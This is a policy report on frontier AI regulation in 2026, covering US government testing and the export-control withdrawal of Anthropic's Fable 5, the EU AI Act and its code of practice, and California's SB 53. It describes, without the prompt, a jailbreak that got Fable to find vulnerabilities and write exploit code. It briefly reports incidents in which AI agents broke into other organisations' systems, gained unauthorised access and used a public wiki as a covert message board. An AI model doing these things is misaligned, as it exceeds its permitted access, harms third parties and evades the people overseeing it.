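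In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration later reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described these as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The department then removed the announcement from its website, though The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the programme had ended.

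Developers largely determine what testers receive. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It also offered them a share of its computing power and technical staff to work beside them. These offers should improve the tests, but they leave the government relying on the developer for the model, some of the expertise and some of the computers.

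The agreements gave testers no power to block a release, and the early tests gave little reason to block one. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told Time that it had found no significant risks that weren't already known.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model changed the politics in Washington in the spring of 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Trump planned to sign an order on testing on 21 May but postponed it over worries about American competitiveness. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, which the version he signed on 2 June cut to 30.

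Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
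2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their own software first.

The White House text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts count them back from its public release. The text sets no minimum, so a company could offer three days and still be taking part. It also sets no interval between the partner release and the public launch, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days while only the partners had the model.

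The process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers. On 10 June, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing not only for cybersecurity but also for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

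The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A company could decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order. PPC Land (2026) cites an analyst who predicted that the leading developers would take part anyway, if only to forestall more invasive regulation. It also quotes a consultant who objected that companies that do little testing could decline. Both could well be right, since a voluntary process is most attractive to companies that already have test results to show.

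### How the government withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offered only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. A jailbreak, or trick that gets past the classifiers, might then reach only the harmless material in this safety margin. Anthropic was most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but nobody had found one for Fable.

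Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a narrower one. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

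Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The company said Fable had already reached hundreds of millions of people. The letter's terms also excluded the British institute, which had helped test Fable before launch.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

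Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, CAISI's assessment gave little support for withdrawing the model.

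### Whether export law reached that far

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

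The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly documented hacking abilities give the claim about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But it calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

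A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

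There are two ways to defend the department's reading. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The essay also considers a second defense, that access might eventually give the technology away through distillation, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on a huge number of its answers. It finds a close parallel in ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run. The rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

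The department could probably have controlled Fable's weights, and perhaps some of its answers. The department's case for controlling all access was much weaker. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before the lawsuit had progressed far.

### Whether the danger justified it

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the government's actions. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. Sacks also said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. If the danger was that serious, speed mattered, and no other federal law gave officials an obvious way to stop a release within hours. Just Security concedes that, without broader safety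 regulation, the department may have had no option but to send one-off private letters.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak unlocked only routine defensive work. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. These results come from the company with the most to lose, but they are specific enough for others to check. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could use the other models.

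The order also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. CEPA argues that it took a valuable tool from people who defend computer networks. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could keep a developer's researchers from working on the flaw that worried the government.

Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard. No developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not apply the rule to anyone else, and Rozenshtein wrote that it reportedly had no plans to. The difference in treatment raised a suspicion of bias, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. In March a federal judge had blocked that designation as retaliation for protected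 speech. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the export order. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made the charge easier to answer.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
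- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. The proposal covers how developers should respond to a serious jailbreak, but a government would still have to decide which score justifies a recall. Anthropic doesn't object to governments having that power. In a statement on the day of the order, it said they should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

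### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was still unavailable. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

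OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It said that it was acting at the government's request and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, that it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

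CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman saying that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. He also praised the government's technical ability. It is hard to say whether the changes made the model safer without knowing what they were.

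Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release its model. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That was formally correct, but OpenAI was deciding less than two weeks after its closest rival had lost its best model overnight, and refusing the administration would have been risky.

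The framework that the June order called for was meant to replace this kind of bargaining with a regular procedure. The White House finished it by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not reveal its contents, although the order classified only the test and the threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended a meeting on 4 August to review the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that they agreed to the arrangement.

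*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an objection from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech". There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but those reasons apply much less to the procedure. Keeping the procedure private also favours the three companies that saw the draft over smaller rivals, which fits the FTC chairman's suspicion that regulation would protect incumbents.

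The secrecy makes it very hard to tell who has complied. When a new model is released, outsiders don't know whether it was above the threshold, whether the developer offered it to the government, or for how long. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but this was before the framework was complete. The only evidence of participation is usually a developer's own announcement, which doesn't show how many other models were not offered.

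### Two institutes with little power of their own

The UK AI Security Institute looked like a stronger tester than its US counterpart in its first two years. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It hired well-known people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so governments can sometimes attract such staff. It also published its testing software and some of its results, and began joint tests with the US institute.

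CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, writes to Lutnick that the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already written a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He wanted the research made public where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

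The June order also shifted the main responsibility for US testing from CAISI to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut the last of these by a third. CAISI still did the testing in the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases, perhaps because it already had the staff and relationships.

These arrangements gave neither institute the power to stop a release. But CAISI is in the same department as the officials who enforce export controls, so its findings can reach someone able to act on them. The British institute has no comparable influence over American developers, and its access to their models can depend on the US government. PPC Land reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to seek US permission before Anthropic would let it examine Mythos.

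Both are limited in what they can do about Chinese models. In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. This finding is more worrying than the one Anthropic described for Fable. But an American export order could not have withdrawn a Chinese model, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

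### Effects on release and training

The testing agreements pass the first step of the five-step test because companies signed them, and the third because testers now examine some models before the public can use them. The public record is less complete. Britain has published some results, while the US government removed its announcement of one set of agreements and kept the later framework private. The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence for the fourth step, a delayed or altered release. The reason for its limited preview is unusually clear because OpenAI cited the government's request at the time. However, the testing agreements did not require the limited preview, and the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI probably complied in part because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

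The order of 12 June is a much simpler case. A public model became unavailable the same evening the order came into force, while competitors with similar abilities stayed on the market. Few other restrictions on AI have such a clear cause. The order also led to a safeguard that Anthropic says it built in response to the reported jailbreak. But no group of developers had agreed to the limit, and the company bound by it learned of the standard only when it failed to meet it.

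The letter had a much smaller effect on development. It restricted who could use two finished models, but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones or set a condition for the next release. It did keep the company's foreign researchers from using its best models for two weeks, which may have slowed some work, though only as a side effect of an export rule.

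## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts into law much of what Washington handled by letter and private agreement in the summer of 2026. It sets duties for developers, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a model, order its withdrawal and fine its developer. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a code of practice they helped shape, which makes the Act the fullest case of co-regulation in AI.

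Most of the Act concerns uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The rules for frontier models take up only five articles, 51 to 55. Developers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute notes in an overview of enforcement.

### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the EU's term for frontier models. A model qualifies if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides it has a comparable impact. Since abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

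By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13), just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would push the total over the threshold.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and both trigger duties without setting a cap. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold, and it will probably have to. As computing gets cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier will exceed the threshold, while better training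 methods may keep a dangerous model below it. The Commission's power to designate a model helps in the latter case if it notices the model in time.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice can be due before training has finished. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers based outside the EU need a representative inside it.

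Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

### How the code turns the duties into steps

Article 55 doesn't explain what counts as an adequate test or an acceptable risk. The safety chapter of the code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), fills this gap with ten commitments, which amount to the following procedure:

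1. The company writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model. It sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. For each serious risk, it defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of ability that call for particular safeguards.
3. It runs lighter tests at set points during development and fuller ones before release, and brings in outside evaluators.
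4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.
6. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

The tiers are much the same as the capability thresholds in the voluntary frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, but the code closes some gaps. At least one tier has to be above anything the model has reached, and the company has to estimate when its models will reach it, so a company can't rely on a framework whose highest threshold its models have already passed. Every signatory also has to assess four risks, so it can't leave out an inconvenient one: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and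 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. A public call lasting 20 business days would count as looking. Because so few testers can examine a frontier model, companies might use the second exception often. The company also chooses its own evaluators, the arrangement Karpf compared to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

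Under the code, a company sends the AI Office its model report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version first. It doesn't have to delay the release while officials read the report, and its own judgement stands unless the Commission intervenes.

The rules for reporting incidents leave less to judgement. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days if the model was involved in a death, and fifteen if it was involved in other serious harm to people, their rights, property or the environment.

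### What each side won in the drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. One of them was Bengio, who had said after the Seoul summit that the companies' promises needed regulation to back them up. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaign groups and representatives of EU countries, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

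The code became less prescriptive for companies during drafting. The second draft included performance indicators, which would have given officials something definite to check. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and said not to expect the indicators back. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk then fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final safety chapter, partly because the drafters merged some of them.

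Civil society's largest loss in the third draft concerned risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to object that assessing these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final code partly reversed this change. A company must consider these risks when identifying the dangers its model poses, but it has more freedom to conclude that they don't apply than it does with the four risks the code names.

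Campaigners for AI safety did better, since outside evaluation and the incident deadlines both survived. The public gained much less than the AI Office did, because a company must publish a summary of its framework or model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Who signed, and what refusal costs

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to have a model near the threshold.

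xAI signed only the safety chapter. It had criticised the copyright rules as overreach, so the part it accepted is the part that matters for dangerous models. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list, not even Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments.

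A company that doesn't sign the code still has every duty in the Act. It has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which probably means more paperwork and less certainty about whether officials will accept the company's evidence. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore has real advantages, but fairly small ones for a company with Meta's legal budget. The code is voluntary, so nobody can punish Meta for refusing to sign it, but officials can punish Meta for failing to do what Article 55 requires.

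WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe up to €900 million. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7 percent, whichever is higher, is for breaking the Act's prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine of these, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and none of them restricts how capable a model may become.

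In the two-developer game, if the Commission caught half of all breaches, a maximum fine of €900 million would deter a developer only if it expected to gain less than €450 million by racing. A lead in frontier AI may well be worth more than that. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market, which has about 450 million people, is probably a greater threat than the fine.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

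Member states have been slow to prepare for their part of the Act, but this matters little for frontier models. The AI Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It has four main powers:

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
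| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None announced |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so some accounts date them to that month.

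The Commission did not name the companies. The requests went mainly to those not already in informal talks with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have received no formal request at that stage, although incidents at the two companies had prompted much of the concern.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October Virkkunen had disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*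 (2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

No voluntary arrangement provided this follow-up. A company that gives the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers can be fined even if its model is safe. Nobody outside the two companies had comparable power over what they disclosed about their White House or Seoul promises.

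Asked in September about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Before ordering any of these measures, it would normally hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that this process could be slow. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later, by which time a developer could have released several generations of models.

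Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute had a technical team of similar size two years earlier, and it doesn't have to impose fines or prepare for court cases. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra by 10 September.

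In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. This may be the more serious weakness. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used. Without it, the AI Office can fine a company for a false answer but may have no way of knowing that the answer was false.

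### Postponements, and the rules that stayed in place

The EU has amended the Act and postponed some of its rules, but not those for frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a package called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The package also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and gives the AI Office more responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own model.

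The original Act also gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This loophole is small for frontier AI because product cycles are short and developers have already replaced most of the models it covers.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the July break-in. OpenAI's best argument would be that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion would cover the unreleased research model behind most of the activity.

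There are reasonable arguments that the Act does cover models used only inside a company. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use, and signatories to the code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Act's preamble also suggests that purely internal use is exempt only if it doesn't affect people's rights, which is hard to claim of agents that took private data from another company. But a preamble has less legal force than an article, and a signatory's promise under the code can't extend the Commission's powers beyond the statute. Until a court rules on this, it is uncertain whether the Act covers internal models, which are the ones that most worry people who fear recursive self-improvement.

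OpenAI appears to have treated the incident as reportable, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story about the company notifying the EU under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

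### The charge that the Act slows Europe and leaves the frontier alone

When Meta refused to sign the code, Kaplan said the code would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on it. That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. They feared that the rules would burden Europe while the most powerful models kept advancing in California and China.

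The complaint about Europe is weak for frontier models. Only a handful of companies train models above the threshold, most of them are American, and they have the same duties as Mistral if they want to sell in the EU. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the delay. A European start-up that uses someone else's model gets more documentation about it than it otherwise would. The complaint was stronger against the rules for high-risk uses, which affect far more European companies, and the EU postponed those rules. In September 2025, 31 campaign groups had urged the EU not to postpone them (Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*).

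The critics are closer to the truth about training. The Act doesn't limit the computing power a developer may use or the capability of its models, and an order under Article 93 can keep a model out of the EU but can't stop a training run in Texas. Defenders reply that developers rarely want to build a separate model for Europe, so European conditions can affect the version everyone gets. That may work for documentation and testing, which cost little compared with training. It would work less well for a rule that required a developer to stop, because the developer could keep the model in-house or sell it elsewhere.

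### What developers did differently

The Act clearly passes the first step of the test because it is in force and most leading Western developers have signed at least the safety chapter. Documents are harder to judge because developers submit their model reports to the AI Office in confidence. Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026. If it has a model above the threshold, it should have sent a framework to the AI Office, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

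Some public documents seem connected to the Act. xAI's overdue framework came out less than three weeks after the Act's duties began, so the timing fits the Act better than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's threshold for hacking appears only in the document it wrote to comply with the new laws, though American state laws may be as responsible for this as Europe's.

The best evidence of changed practice is in incident reporting. In early September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report. Regnier would not give the date but said such reports are "not just a tick-box". Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation, which, if true, would raise doubts about whether the company met a duty to report without undue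 delay. Still, OpenAI had to explain the incident to an authority that can penalize it for an inadequate explanation.

Regular access for testers is harder to credit to the Act. Anthropic offered ENISA one of its Mythos models before August, while the Commission still could not demand access. But Virkkunen was already pointing out that access would soon become mandatory (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), so the offer was not entirely voluntary.

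There is almost no public evidence that these rules have delayed or altered models. The best-known cases of AI products arriving late in Europe date from 2024, before the duties for general-purpose models began. Meta withheld its Llama models that could interpret images, mainly because of uncertainty over data protection law, and Apple postponed several AI features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Both companies kept developing the products and released them elsewhere. European users abruptly lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a letter from the US Commerce Department.

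OpenAI released Astra a month after the Commission gained its powers, and did not cite the AI Act among its reasons for adding safeguards. It may still have had the Act in mind, since a company facing questions from a regulator has reason to be careful about what it says. No developer has publicly given the Act as its reason for stopping a training run or holding back a frontier model, and the AI Office has not ordered any developer to do either.

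## US state laws and the federal bills

In the United States, the laws that bind frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois now legally require the safety frameworks that companies had promised voluntarily in Seoul. Legislators in California and New York first passed bills that would also have restricted the release of dangerous models. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed hers only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the restriction.

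### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

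Newsom had a point about SB 1047's threshold, because computing power is only a proxy for capability. But SB 53, the successor bill he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold probably wasn't the main obstacle. A bigger difference between the bills is that SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of any model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a prior version of the same law.

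SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They have to:

- publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally
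- publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, including a summary of their risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

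Smaller frontier developers only have to report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

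The state can also fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes a company's promises about its own conduct enforceable, which the Seoul commitments did not do. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause, would be lawful.

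A framework can also meet the law's requirements without containing much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay on federal AI legislation, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI's framework, which covers the required topics in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have nothing to report if a foreign intelligence service stole its best model. A signatory to the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the same theft. A later California Assembly analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that required outside audits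 only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits.

Its protection for whistleblowers is stronger. An employee can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the employee is then punished and shows that the warning contributed to this, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed something alarming during a training run might not qualify.

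### What the maximum fine would deter

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest large frontier developers, which have revenue just above $500 million, and about 0.003 percent for a developer with revenue of $30 billion. The EU could fine a company of that size up to $900 million.

Suppose this developer's framework requires another week of testing before it can release a model that would raise its revenue by 10 percent. Skipping the test would bring in about $58 million. Even if the state found out and imposed the maximum fine, the company would be about $57 million ahead. Fines would exceed the gain only if the state could prove at least 58 separate violations.

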